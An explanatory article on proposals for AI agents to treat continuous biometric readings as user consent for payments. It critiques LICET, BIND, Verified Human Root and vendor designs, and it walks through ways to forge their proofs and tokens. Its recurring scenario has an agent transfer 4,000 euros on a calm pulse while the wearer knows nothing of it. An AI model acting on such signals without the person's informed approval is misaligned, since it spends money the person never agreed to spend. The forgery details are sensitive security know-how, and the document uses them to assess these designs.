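# When AI agents act on continuous biometric signals as proof of user consent

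## What it would mean for an agent to read consent from the body

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as paying for things, sending messages or changing software. Before an agent does anything that matters, someone has to establish whether the person agrees. Usually the agent shows the proposed action on a screen and waits for a tap. Some designers propose that the agent, or the bank or shop it deals with, instead take a reading from the body of the wearer (the person who wears the sensor and for whom the agent acts) and treat a familiar pulse or a certain pattern of brain activity as consent.

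### Why approval has become a problem

In June 2026 Visa announced that it had put its payment network inside ChatGPT, so that the chatbot could buy products as well as recommend them. In *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report an example from Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, in which a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150 and ChatGPT finds and buys a pair. Visa (2026) promised that these transactions would stay within user permissions such as spending limits, merchant categories or required approvals, but Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reports that the companies did not yet know exactly what users would see. Forestell expects that at first most purchases will still go back to the customer as a notification to approve, but he asked people to imagine doing that a thousand times, until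 the agent says, "Do you want me to just not check?"

Businesses that run agents have the same problem on a larger scale. In *AI Identity*, a survey of identity systems for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) find that agents already carry out transactions mostly without continuous human supervision. They judge that one proposed scheme, which sends consent requests to a human over a separate channel, is too slow to keep up with agents. People who get that many requests may also stop reading them.

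A common compromise sorts actions by risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers. The agent carries out and logs routine, reversible actions, notifies the user of others without waiting for a reply, and stops for an explicit yes before anything irreversible or costly. This reduces the number of questions, but the user must still answer those about the riskiest actions. Evidence of what the person wanted is also still needed. Ortutay and Sweet report that when a customer disputes a purchase, Visa will still ask whether the customer really intended to make it. A body signal looks attractive here because it seems to offer evidence of intention without a question.

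### Authentication, authorisation, approval, consent

Visa expects customers of shopping agents to ask "What did I authorize?" Answering that question requires distinguishing authentication, authorisation, approval and consent. Authentication is checking who someone is, authorisation is granting permission for an action, and approval is a person's yes to one particular action. Consent is permission that is informed, voluntary, specific and revocable, and it changes what another party may do. Moving money out of someone's account is a service if they consented, but may be theft if they didn't.

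The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the rules that federal agencies follow for online identity, defines authorising in its *Glossary* as a decision to grant access, "typically automated by evaluating a subject's attributes". Under this definition, a bank's software can authorise a payment that no person has approved. The glossary also defines "authentication intent", which sounds closer to consent but is much narrower. It means requiring the user to do something during login, such as pressing a button, so that malware cannot log in without the user's knowledge. Someone who logs in on purpose has shown that they intend to log in, but has not yet agreed to pay anybody.

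### What the sensors measure

A biometric signal is any measurement of the body used to recognise a person or infer their state. Proposals for agents use five main kinds.

| Signal | What the sensor measures | Where | What the wearer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG (photoplethysmography) | Changes in blood volume at each heartbeat, from light shone into the skin | Wrist or finger | Nothing |
| ECG (electrocardiogram) | Electrical activity of the heart | Chest electrodes, or a watch plus a fingertip | Nothing with chest electrodes; with a watch, hold a finger on the sensor |
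| EDA (electrodermal activity) | Changes in skin conductance caused by sweat glands | Wrist, palm or fingers | Nothing |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrical activity of the brain | Electrodes on the scalp | Nothing, or a deliberate mental task, depending on the system |
| EMG (electromyography) | Electrical activity of muscles | Skin over the muscle, often the forearm | Tense the muscle, though involuntary tension registers too |

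For consent, it matters most whether a signal is continuous, meaning that the device records it all the time without any act by the wearer. PPG is the standard example, since most smartwatches already carry the optical sensor. Shao, Liang and colleagues (2025) prefer it to ECG for that reason in *Know Me by My Pulse*, though they concede that ECG gives a cleaner waveform and that movement and stray light disturb PPG. A fingertip ECG requires the wearer to put a finger on the sensor. If a screen has just shown a question, that touch can answer it, and the heart trace only helps to show whose finger it was.

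EEG can record both deliberate and involuntary signals. A passive brain-computer interface infers a person's mental state from brain signals they don't produce on purpose. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) examines whether such a system can detect mental workload and agreement while someone talks to an AI agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses the error-related potential, an involuntary brain response to perceiving a mistake. Both papers treat the signal as feedback for improving a machine's behaviour, not as permission. Using their methods to establish consent would be harder because a misread signal that only adds some noise to training data could move money if a bank's agent acted on it.

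These measurements also don't directly show the state a designer wants to know about. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts it, heart rate, skin conductance and neural activity "remain measurements, not direct access to experience", and the same trace may mean different things in different users and contexts. For example, a fast pulse can come from alarm or from climbing stairs.

### How often a recognition system gets it wrong

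A system that recognises people by their pulse usually scores how closely the current reading matches a stored pattern and accepts the reading if the score meets a threshold. Its two error rates are the false acceptance rate, which is the share of impostor attempts it accepts, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of genuine attempts it rejects.

Suppose strangers try to use a wristband 1,000 times and its owner also tries 1,000 times. With a strict threshold, it accepts 5 of the strangers' attempts (0.5%) and rejects 120 of the owner's (12%). A looser threshold rejects the owner less often but accepts strangers more often. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates match, for example 3% if there are 30 errors in each group. Researchers use it to compare systems with a single number, but a bank would normally choose a stricter threshold.

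The invented figures are close to real ones. Shao and colleagues recorded 26 volunteers with a research smartwatch and reported a false acceptance rate of 0.48%, a false rejection rate of 11.77% and an equal error rate of 2.76%. The false acceptance rate probably makes the system look more secure than it is. The model's task seems to have been to identify which of the 26 people a reading came from, so its mistakes were spread across 25 wrong identities, and 11.77% divided by 25 is about 0.47%. A low rate calculated this way is weak evidence that the system would keep out a determined stranger. Even at face value, it means 48 false acceptances in 10,000 attempts, while NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most one, and allow biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the person holds.

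Errors add up with continuous use. The smartwatch system judges four-second stretches of pulse and issues a decision every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. At the reported rate, it would wrongly reject its owner about 210 times an hour if each decision counted alone, so the designers suggest taking a majority vote over several. But a vote can only help the system identify whose pulse it is, and none of these error rates include payments that the owner did not want.

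### The inference in six premises

Take an agent that looks after someone's household accounts and wants to transfer 4,000 euros to a builder. Under the three-tier scheme this is a case for stopping and asking. Instead, the agent consults the wearer's wristband, which reports a familiar, calm pulse, and concludes that the wearer consents. For that conclusion to hold, six things have to be true:

1. The reading came from a living body just now.
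2. The body is the account holder's.
3. The person knows this action is proposed.
4. The person wants it done.
5. The person is free and able to decide.
6. The person has given permission in a form the agent may rely on.

The pulse is relevant evidence for premises 1 and 2. A heartbeat is a sign of liveness, meaning that the reading came from a living body at the time claimed, and the shape of the pulse wave carries some information about whose body it is. An attacker may be able to fake either.

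A calm, familiar pulse is poor evidence for premise 3. A sleeping wearer has a familiar pulse, calmer than at any time of day, but knows nothing about the builder's money. The problem isn't limited to sleep, because a reading supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the wearer's pulse is calm 80% of the time when no payment is in mind and 60% of the time while deciding whether to part with 4,000 euros. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the wearer knew about the transfer should, on seeing a calm pulse, lower that estimate to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%, so calm would be slight evidence against awareness. With other numbers the effect could vanish or reverse, but it is hard to see how it could become strong, because people are calm for most of the day for reasons unrelated to their finances.

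NIST's guidelines apply similar reasoning to faces. A phone's front camera may capture its owner's face while the owner is doing something else, so a face match "does not necessarily constitute intent", and the guidelines require an explicit mechanism such as a button. A wristband that reads the pulse all day to track sleep and exercise gives even less reason to connect a particular reading with a particular request.

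A wearer who does know about the transfer may still not want it. For example, the wearer may have calmly decided to withhold the money because the builder left the job half done. To infer premise 4 from the pulse, a designer needs a claim about how wanting and not wanting differ in the body, and evidence that the difference holds across people and over time.

Calm looks most useful for premise 5, since threats tend to frighten people. *LICET* (Pereira, 2026), a draft protocol for authorising agents, builds on that idea. But a decision can fail to be free or competent without the wearer being afraid. If a fraudster has sent the wearer a convincing message with new bank details for the builder, the wearer will be relaxed about the transfer because the deception worked. Sedation may make a wearer even calmer while impairing their judgment.

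Premise 6 is of another type because it concerns permission rather than a hidden state. Suppose the wearer knows about a transfer of more than 1,000 euros, is glad of it and is under no pressure, but told the agent last month never to send that much without a typed code. Without the code, the agent has no permission to make the payment, whatever the wearer's state of mind. Similarly, being willing to lend a neighbour the car is different from having lent it. A person also has no obvious way to refuse through an involuntary signal, such as a pulse, that they cannot hold back.

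Designers can try to fill these gaps by showing a prompt on the wristband, training a decoder on brain signals, modeling the bodily signs of duress, or having the wearer agree beforehand that a certain reading will count as a yes. Each method adds something beyond the continuous signal that needs its own evidence, and an accurate sensor cannot make up for weakness in that evidence. If a perfect sensor made premises 1 and 2 certain, and each of the other four were 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

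### What the proponents hope to gain

The wish for fewer interruptions is the easiest motive to share. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* presents implicit signals as information that requires no extra effort from the user, and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* cites as their advantage that they don't interrupt the task. But this motive is also the most demanding, because an agent that stops asking altogether and treats the signal as the answer needs all six premises to hold.

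Protecting against stolen credentials requires much less. Passwords leak, and a login at nine in the morning doesn't show who is at the keyboard at noon. *PSEA Token Profile* (2026), a draft standard for signed records of approval, attributes the risks of hijacked sessions, malware and unattended devices to the gap between having once presented valid credentials and approving a specific action now. Continuous pulse readings can close part of that gap. A thief who has the password but not the wearer's pulse fails premise 2, and the agent can refuse the 4,000-euro payment on that ground alone. The pulse doesn't help when the agent makes a mistake or accepts a false invoice while the right person is wearing the wristband nearby.

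The remaining motive is access. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, a 2025 paper on measuring brain activity with near-infrared light, gives availability to all user groups as one reason for looking beyond explicit feedback. Someone who is paralysed may be unable to tap a screen, and an agent that accepts only taps prevents them from managing their own money. This is a good argument for offering other ways to answer. A small muscle contraction, a held gaze or a practised mental task can each be a deliberate response to a request, and each allows the person to refuse. A passive reading does not, and it would take away a means of objecting from people who already have the fewest.

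## How current proposals turn a body signal into permission

Three designs from the summer of 2026 connect a reading of a person's body to what an AI agent may do. LICET assesses the wearer's physical state each time an agent requests permission. BIND mixes a face sample into a token that the agent carries. The Verified Human Root draft records that a live person was present when a chain of delegation began. None proves that the person agreed to a particular payment. BIND comes closest because the agent presents the powers it is requesting before the person gives the face sample.

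### LICET's nine steps

Christian Rodrigues Pereira of the Brazilian company eColabs published LICET as an Internet-Draft, the format for proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and it has no formal standing in the standards process, according to the IETF's notice on such drafts (see, for example, ten Oever's *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol Considerations*, 2017). The current version of LICET is dated 2 July 2026 and expires on 3 January 2027.

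Pereira argues that existing methods can show who authorised an action but not whether that person was free, conscious and mentally competent at the time, and calls this the "intent gap". To close it, LICET adds a server that holds a master secret key and decides on each request. In the case of the agent that wants to pay a builder 4,000 euros, the protocol would run as follows:

1. The agent sends the server a description of the action, its own identifier, the target (the builder's account) and the time.
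2. The server tells the wearable to record the wearer's body for at least 60 seconds.
3. The server checks the recording and refuses the request if any check fails.
4. The server computes an "intent hash", a short fingerprint of the request.
5. It derives a secret key for this one request.
6. It uses that key to compute a "biometric signature" over the fingerprint and some of the readings.
7. It produces a proof that outside auditors can check without seeing the readings.
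8. It adds an entry to a ledger.
9. It sends the agent the fingerprint, signature, proof and ledger number, and the agent makes the payment.

Step 3 checks the ECG first. The server reduces the recording to a list of numbers describing the shape of the heartbeat, chiefly the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the heart's main chambers contract. It compares this list with one stored at enrolment using cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Pereira recommends accepting scores of 0.85 or more.

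That threshold means little until someone specifies which numbers go into the list. Suppose the list held three ordinary timings, 160, 90 and 400 milliseconds for the wearer and 130, 110 and 360 for a stranger. The cosine similarity would be about 0.997, so the stranger would pass easily. Better-chosen features could separate people far more sharply, but Pereira describes standardising these features as an open problem and gives no false acceptance or false rejection rate for the threshold.

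The server then checks EDA, which LICET uses as its sign of liveness. It calculates how many standard deviations the wearer's skin conductance is above or below their baseline, and the result must exceed a threshold. The draft doesn't recommend a value for that threshold. If the wearable has no EDA sensor, the server logs that it could not verify liveness and continues. The Apple Watch, the only device Pereira names as a source of ECG, has no EDA sensor.

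The server also looks for the effects of certain drugs, measures how far the readings are from the wearer's calm baseline, and refuses if blood oxygen is below 90%. Pereira published the first version of the draft on 29 June 2026. It called for only ten seconds of recording and had no step for recognising the wearer, so any calm person wearing the device could have passed. A revision three days later added the ECG match but left the cryptography unchanged.

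### Where the wearer drops out of the cryptography

The formula for the intent hash is

h = SHA-256(action || agent identifier || target || time)

where || means joining the items end to end. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, which turns any input into 256 bits in such a way that nobody can practically find two inputs with the same output. An auditor can therefore use h to confirm which request the server processed. But all four inputs come from the agent. If the agent has misread the wearer's instructions, or has accepted a fraudster's bank details, h will identify the wrong payment perfectly. "Request hash" would be a more accurate name.

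Joining the items without separators also means that different requests can have the same hash. If agent "07" asks to "transfer EUR 400" and agent "7" asks to "transfer EUR 4000", both joined strings begin "transfer EUR 40007", so the hashes are identical when the target and time are the same. *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017), which specifies the kind of proof LICET uses, requires a clear boundary between the items in the proof's hash and recommends putting each item's length in front of it. LICET needs the same precaution for its request hash.

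To derive the key for a request, the server feeds its master key and h into HKDF, a standard method for producing many keys from one secret. A thief who steals one of these keys learns nothing about the others. The biometric signature is then

σ = HMAC(h || heart rate || blood oxygen || heart rate variability || time, request key)

An HMAC is a checksum that is made and checked with the same secret key, whereas anyone can check an ordinary digital signature with a public key. Only the server has the HMAC key, and the wearer has no key. The server's operator, or someone who has stolen the master key, could therefore make up a heart rate of 62 and a blood oxygen of 98% and get a valid σ without any wearable. Pereira acknowledges that a stolen master key exposes every request key, and requires operators to protect it with dedicated hardware or an equivalent.

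The signature's inputs also leave out the ECG match and the EDA result, which were supposed to establish whose body it was. Neither the agent's request nor the ledger entry has a field for the wearer's identity, so an auditor couldn't tell from the complete record of an approval who had given it.

### A proof that anyone can make

LICET's proof is meant to convince outsiders without revealing anybody's heart rate. It relies on a public point G on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is easy to multiply G by a secret number but practically impossible to work backwards from the result. With q standing for the number of points available, the server does the following:

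1. It turns the signature into a secret number, w = SHA-256(σ || h) mod q.
2. It computes a public key, PK = wG.
3. It picks a random number r and computes R = rG.
4. It computes a challenge, c = SHA-256(R || PK || h) mod q.
5. It computes a response, s = r − cw mod q, and publishes R, c, s and PK.

The auditor recomputes c and checks that sG + cPK = R. This equation always holds for an honest server, because (r − cw)G + cwG = rG. Pereira concludes that an auditor who completes both checks knows a valid biometric signature existed for the request.

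This doesn't follow, because the equations show only that whoever made the proof knew w, the number behind the public key PK. They don't show that w came from a signature, or that the signature came from a body. A forger can pick a random number as w, compute the matching PK, and follow the remaining steps for any action they like. The forgery passes because the auditor has no independent record of what PK should be.

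Hao describes a version of the proof that uses powers of a number modulo a prime instead of points on a curve, so the forgery can be shown with small numbers. This example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps. A forger who has never met the wearer picks 7 as the secret and publishes 2⁷ mod 23 = 13 as the public key. With 5 as the random number, R is 2⁵ mod 23 = 9. If the hash gives a challenge of 3, the response is 5 − 3 × 7 = −16, which equals 6 modulo 11. The auditor computes 2⁶ × 13³ mod 23, gets 9, which matches R, and accepts the proof.

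In the scheme that Hao specifies, the prover publishes a public key during setup, before proving anything, and the hash includes an identifier for the prover, which the verifier must check. LICET has neither safeguard, and it couldn't register its public keys in advance because every request produces a new one.

An auditor could detect a forged LICET proof by its absence from the server's ledger, but would then be trusting the operator's records, and the proof would add nothing. The server could give the same assurance more simply by signing h and its decision with an ordinary registered key.

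The ledger also offers limited protection against a dishonest operator. Each entry's hash includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. Anyone who kept a copy of a recent hash would notice the change. If nobody did, the operator can rewrite an entry, recompute the later hashes and present a consistent history. Pereira requires a public mechanism that reports whether the chain is intact, but the operator runs it.

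### A calm wearer who has not heard of the builder

None of the nine steps shows the wearer the action or asks for an answer. Suppose the wearer is reading on the sofa, with a chest strap recording ECG and a wristband recording EDA, when the agent requests the transfer. A minute later, the server has readings that show a familiar heartbeat, ordinary skin conductance, enough oxygen and a body close to its calm baseline. With every component working as the draft specifies, the server issues the token, and the wearer first learns of the payment from a bank statement.

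A watch would make this less likely, since the wearer has to touch it to take an ECG. But the draft doesn't require the watch to explain why it wants a reading, and people who are used to health checks may simply comply. The draft also lists a function for authorising from data the wearable has pushed to the server, which might let a reading taken for another purpose approve a payment.

Pereira mentions "manual confirmation" once, saying an implementation should ask for it when the wearer's resting heart rate differs from the baseline by more than 15%, or when skin conductance falls below half its usual level. The draft doesn't say what the wearer would see or confirm. Because only unusual readings trigger the request, the calm wearer on the sofa would never be asked to confirm.

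### Five yeses and four trust levels

Pereira compares LICET with passwords, fixed biometrics, passkeys and digital signatures in a table with columns for identity, liveness, freedom from coercion, intact cognition and resistance to drugs. Only LICET gets a yes in every column, but the table doesn't cover whether the person knew about the action.

The rest of the draft is more cautious. Pereira writes that the comparison with the calm baseline "does not claim to detect coercion with certainty" and that LICET makes coercion harder rather than impossible. That may be a worthwhile aim, but it doesn't justify an unqualified yes. The only dedicated test for intact cognition is the blood oxygen threshold, which a drunk or confused person would usually pass.

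The draft also grades how far a server can trust that a reading came from a real sensor:

| Level | What vouches for the reading | Pereira's example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because software simulates the reading | Development only |
| L1 | The phone's operating system signs it | Bluetooth wearables with Apple's or Android's health software |
| L2 | A key in the device's hardware signs it | Pixel Watch 2 with a security chip |
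| L3 | Secure hardware receives it directly from the sensor | No consumer device yet |

Pereira forbids anyone who relies on LICET to treat L0 or L1 readings as proof of a genuine measurement. This excludes most of the equipment in the draft. The Apple Watch's ECG reaches the server through Apple's health software, which is L1. EDA is compulsory from L2 upwards, and the draft lists the WHOOP 5 and the Samsung Galaxy Watch 7 as EDA devices. Its example of an L2 device, the Pixel Watch 2, is on neither the ECG list nor the EDA list. So the draft doesn't show that any combination of the devices it names can provide all the checks at a level Pereira would accept as genuine. The baseline has a similar weakness, since the wearer supplies it and Pereira treats it only as supporting evidence.

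### BIND's face-locked token

In *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026) of Michigan State University describe BIND, which they presented in August. The user gives one face sample when handing over a task, and the agent carries the resulting token until it needs to act. BIND doesn't use a continuous signal or try to judge anyone's state of mind.

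An identity provider stores a template of the user's face as a string of bits, b. A separate token provider issues the credentials that let agents into accounts. To begin, the agent works out what powers the task requires and presents this scope, together with its own identifier, to the user. For the builder's payment, the scope might be one transfer of up to 4,000 euros to a particular account today. LICET has no such step, though Benjamin and colleagues don't describe what the user would see. The token then takes four operations:

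1. Encrypt the agent's identifier and scope with the token provider's public key: x = Encrypt(agent || scope).
2. Add redundancy with an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a receiver repair a noisy radio message: A = Encode(x).
3. Take a fresh face sample, convert it into a bit string b̃ as long as A, and combine the two: S = b̃ ⊕ A.
4. Join S to the user's encrypted identifier and a hash of x. This is the delegation token.

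The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, so applying the same string twice cancels it out. To act, the agent sends the token to the identity provider, which looks up the stored template and computes b ⊕ S. The result is A with errors wherever the template and the fresh sample differ. If there are few enough errors, the code removes them and recovers x, and the hash confirms that x is correct. The token provider decrypts x, reads the agent's identifier and scope, and issues credentials. Both providers keep logs so that an auditor can trace the action to a person.

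Cryptographers call this construction a fuzzy commitment. As a small example, let x be 10 and suppose the code repeats each bit three times, so A is 111000. If the fresh face sample is 101101, then S is 010101. The stored template, 100101, differs from the sample in one bit, and combining it with S gives 110000. A majority vote in each group of three recovers 10. Combining a stranger's template, 010110, with S gives 000011, which decodes to 01 and fails the hash check.

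The real system uses longer strings. At the best setting, encoding turns a 1,024-bit agent token into 3,072 bits, and the code can correct errors in roughly 14 to 15% of them. Benjamin and colleagues report a true match rate of 96% with no false matches on CFP-FF, a set of frontal face photographs, meaning the system rejected 4% of genuine users and accepted no impostors. With the same face model, the true match rate was 93.27% on a second set of photographs, with a false match rate of 0.12%, and 89.16% on a third, with no false matches. Longer tokens lowered the true match rate, which fell to 84.8% on CFP-FF with 4,096-bit tokens.

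"No false matches" also depends on how many impostors the researchers tried. Every true and false match rate they report for the complete system on CFP-FF is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 comparisons. A system with an actual error rate as high as 0.6%, or 60 in 10,000, could plausibly make no errors in 500 independent attempts. NIST's limit is one in 10,000, so the test is too small to show whether BIND would meet it.

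### Could someone else make a BIND token?

Most people have photographs of their face online, so a face is not much of a secret. Anyone can also get the public keys and the neural networks that turn a photograph into numbers. The token contains no signature made with the user's private key, and the equations include no check that the fresh sample came from a living person.

A forger who has only a photograph and the public keys still needs the user's transformation key. Benjamin and colleagues use this term for the random values, specific to each user, that the system uses to scramble face measurements before turning them into bits. Without the key, the forger's bits would match the template no better than chance. But the user has to store the key somewhere, and the researchers assumed in all their tests that an attacker had stolen it. With the key, a forger who had a good enough photograph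 could make a token for any agent and any scope.

The paper's formulas imply that a thief with the transformation key could pass without any face data, a worse problem that its experiments don't cover. Part of the key is a random vector that the system adds to both the template and the fresh sample, so that two samples of the same face are similar enough for the code to repair the differences. This also makes other people's samples more similar to the template. Suppose the code can repair 14% of bits and the designers want to accept faces whose original cosine similarity is at least 0.3. By the formulas, the random vector must then be about 2.5 times as strong as the face measurements. An average stranger's bits would differ from the template in about 17% of places, just outside the limit. If the thief submitted only the scrambled random vector, its bits would differ in about 12% of places,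 and it would pass. Under these assumptions, the security of BIND depends entirely on keeping an ordinary stored key secret, which biometrics were supposed to make unnecessary.

The identity provider is another weak point because it stores the template as plain bits, and a template works in the equations as well as a fresh sample does. A dishonest employee, or someone who has copied the database, could therefore make tokens in a user's name. A user whose template had leaked would have good reason to deny having delegated a task, even though Benjamin and colleagues call the system non-repudiable, meaning that users cannot credibly make such a denial.

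The paper's short security discussion derives the token's protection from known properties of fuzzy commitment and the error-correcting code. It concedes that an attacker who knows the key can reverse two of the three scrambling steps, and it leaves "a more rigorous security analysis" to future work. It doesn't discuss forgery from a photograph. Adding a liveness check on the face sample and a signature from a key inside the user's phone would block the simplest attacks, but most of the protection would then come from the signature.

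Even with better cryptography, BIND would not require the user to be present when the agent acts. The user presents their face when they delegate the task, but the identity provider later compares only two stored strings. If the builder abandons the job in the meantime, the token still opens unless its scope has expired. Sub-agents that join a task later must get their own tokens from the user, which Benjamin and colleagues regard as a possible inconvenience. They suggest requiring explicit delegation only for critical tasks.

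### One live person at the head of a chain

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. The wearer's household agent might give the builder's invoice to a payments agent, which calls a bank's agent. In *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, an individual Internet-Draft of August 2026, Zagarella (2026) points out that such a chain usually starts with a key or an account, which someone may have stolen or shared. He proposes starting it with a record of a living, identified person instead.

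The record begins with what Zagarella calls a liveness event, a single biometric check that a particular person was alive and present. An issuer, such as an identity company, then signs a statement containing a reference to the person, the time and general type of the check, and a web address for confirming that the statement is still valid. The statement contains no face images or other biometric data. A unique number ties it to a single occasion when the person creates a delegation or opens a session, so an attacker can't copy it onto another delegation. For decisions that need several people, the statement can require separate checks on, say, three out of five named directors.

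Each agent in the chain can narrow the powers it passes on but cannot remove the reference to the original statement. A bank that receives a request at the end of the chain must find the statement, check the issuer's signature and the unique number, and confirm that the biometric check was recent enough and that nobody has revoked the statement. If anything is missing, the bank must refuse the request. If the person revokes the statement, the whole chain loses its authority.

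The signature comes from an identified issuer, so a forger can't simply invent a key, as with LICET's proof. The bank learns that this issuer vouched for a live person at the start of the chain. How far the bank can rely on that depends on the issuer, because Zagarella deliberately leaves the choice and quality of the biometric check to outside certification.

The bank doesn't learn whether that person knew about the payment. "Recent enough" refers to the time between the biometric check and the start of the delegation, not between the check and the action. Suppose the wearer passes a face check on Monday and delegates the household accounts a minute later. On Thursday, the payments agent sends 4,000 euros to the builder. The statement still counts as recent enough under the draft's definition, but the wearer may not have heard of the invoice. The wearer may still have permitted the payment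 if the delegation covered payments of this kind, but the evidence for that is in the delegation's terms, which the statement doesn't include.

Zagarella presents the statement as a means of accountability, which lets an investigator find out years later which person was responsible for an agent. It isn't presented as proof that the person approved each action. Knowing whom to hold responsible is useful even when that person never saw the payment, much as a company is responsible for what its employees do.

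### Vendors' heartbeat checks

Some companies that sell biometric systems propose checking consent repeatedly. In an undated article for the biometrics company Aware, Lazzouni recommends that businesses "periodically re-verify user consent" through biometric "heartbeat" checks, especially for high-risk actions. "Heartbeat" is a computing term for a regular signal that a system is still running. The article's examples are face and voice checks, not pulse readings.

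The article doesn't specify what the user would be asked to approve in such a check. In one passage, a quick face or voice check confirms the user's consent before an agent upgrades a flight or rebalances a portfolio. If the user sees the proposed change first, this is an ordinary approval with a biometric check attached. In another passage, Lazzouni recommends passive liveness detection that works "seamlessly in the background". A check that runs in the background gives the user nothing to agree to, however often it runs. Lazzouni also advises businesses to show users when and how their agents act. This would help, but Lazzouni doesn't describe a procedure for connecting what the user saw with the result of the check.

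Other vendors make the narrower claim that identity needs continuous checking. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* quotes Henry Patishman of the identity company Regula, who argues that a single login is no longer enough and that agents require "identity assurance throughout the whole journey". The article also covers a paper by Herve Tourpe and Sonja Davidovic of the International Monetary Fund, who observe that current payment checks rely on a person explicitly approving each transaction. They call for ways to verify both the agent's identity and the authority the user has delegated to it. Repeated face checks would do little to verify that authority, because a face doesn't show what the user has allowed the agent to do.

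ZeroBiometrics, another vendor, puts those terms into a signed document. Biometric Update's *ZeroBiometrics details how biometric AI agent authorization suite works* describes a biometric signing ceremony that produces a grant specifying what the agent may do. The signing key comes from the user's face, and the company doesn't store the face data. A certificate contains the matching public key, so verifiers have a known key to check against, which LICET lacks. A gateway sits between the agent and the services it uses. The article includes no test results and doesn't describe what the user sees before signing.

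The table compares when each proposal reads the body signal, whether it ties that reading to a particular action, and whether the person sees the action first.

| Design | When it reads the body | Tied to the action? | Shown to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LICET | Once per request, for at least 60 seconds | Yes, to the agent's description of it | No |
| BIND | Once, when the user delegates a task | Yes, to the agent and its scope | Yes, but with no specified display |
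| Verified Human Root | Once, close to the start of a delegation | No, only to the start of the delegation | Not covered |
| Lazzouni's heartbeat checks | Repeatedly | Not specified | Recommended, but with no specified method |
| ZeroBiometrics' signed grant | Once, at signing | Yes, to what the agent may do | Not described |

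## Whether the signal comes from the right person and from a living body

Inferring consent from a calm pulse assumes that the reading just came from a living body and that the body is the account holder's. These assumptions can fail by chance, when a stranger's pulse happens to resemble the owner's, or through forgery, when someone imitates the owner's signal at the sensor or replaces the data afterwards. Researchers usually estimate how often chance errors occur by comparing volunteers' recordings with one another. Those volunteers weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the error rates don't predict how often a forger would succeed.

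### Who the impostors were

Shao and colleagues presented their smartwatch study at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. Their watch shines green, red and infrared light into the skin and samples four channels 25 times a second, a low rate that saves battery. A neural network predicts which of the 26 volunteers is wearing the watch from each four-second window of data.

The reported false acceptance rate of 0.48% comes from tests in which the other enrolled volunteers served as impostors, and the network had trained on recordings from all of them. It probably would not have trained on the pulse of someone who stole the watch, so the rate may not apply to a real thief.

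The way the researchers divided the recordings may also have made the test easier. They used about 60% of each person's windows for training and 20% for testing, and each window shared two seconds of signal with the next. If they assigned windows at random, as is usual with this kind of split, about 84% of the test windows overlapped with at least one training window.

A second, smaller test was more realistic. Twenty people each wore the watch for about 55 minutes to record their pulse, and training a personal model on each recording took another 49 minutes. Each person then handed the watch to two impostors whose pulses were not in the training data, and each impostor wore it for two and a half minutes. The system could output "unknown" when it was less than 80% confident, and it smoothed its results by taking a majority vote over five decisions. Shao and colleagues report that the system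 rejected every impostor, excluding a warm-up period of about two minutes.

This result is encouraging, but 40 short sessions can't establish a very low error rate. Even if 7% of impostors could get through, 40 independent sessions would produce no failures about one time in twenty.

The results also depended heavily on the training data and the sensor. A model trained only on resting pulses reached about 41.5% accuracy on a mix of sitting, walking and typing, compared with 88% for one trained on all three. With a single green channel, the most common light in commercial wearables, accuracy was about 43.5%. A designer can't assume the published rates will hold on the watch a customer already owns.

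### Nine acceptances an hour

A thief might put on the wristband of the wearer whose agent wants to pay the builder 4,000 euros. If the rates did carry over, the thief could expect about 9 false acceptances in an hour of 1,800 decisions (0.0048 × 1,800).

If a single acceptance is enough to release a payment, and each error is independent of the others, the thief's chance of at least one acceptance within the hour is

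1 − (1 − 0.0048)¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998

The thief's chance of being accepted at least once passes 50% after 144 decisions, or just under five minutes. A system that met NIST's limit of one false acceptance in 10,000 would lower that chance to about 16% each hour. An error rate that is tolerable for a few login attempts can be far too high for a system that checks continuously.

The errors aren't independent, because consecutive windows share half their signal and one odd stretch of pulse can cause two errors in a row. But the overlap makes little difference to this calculation. If we count only every second decision, the windows don't overlap, and the thief still has 900 chances an hour and succeeds with a probability of about 98.7%.

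Lasting resemblance between two people matters much more. In the extreme case, the system would always accept one impostor in 208 and never accept the others. The average false acceptance rate would still be 0.48%, but a randomly chosen thief would have only a 0.48% chance of success, however long they wore the band. The rare thief who resembled the owner could make payments all day undetected. The average rate is the same in both cases, so a bank also needs to know how the errors are distributed among impostors.

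### Two people the watch confused

Shao and colleagues published a table of how often their system mistook each volunteer for each of the others. More than half of the possible pairings produced no errors. But the system mistook participant 43 for participant 49 in 71 of 329 windows, or about 22%, which is 45 times the average false acceptance rate. It mistook participant 49 for participant 43 in 38 of 349 windows, or about 11%.

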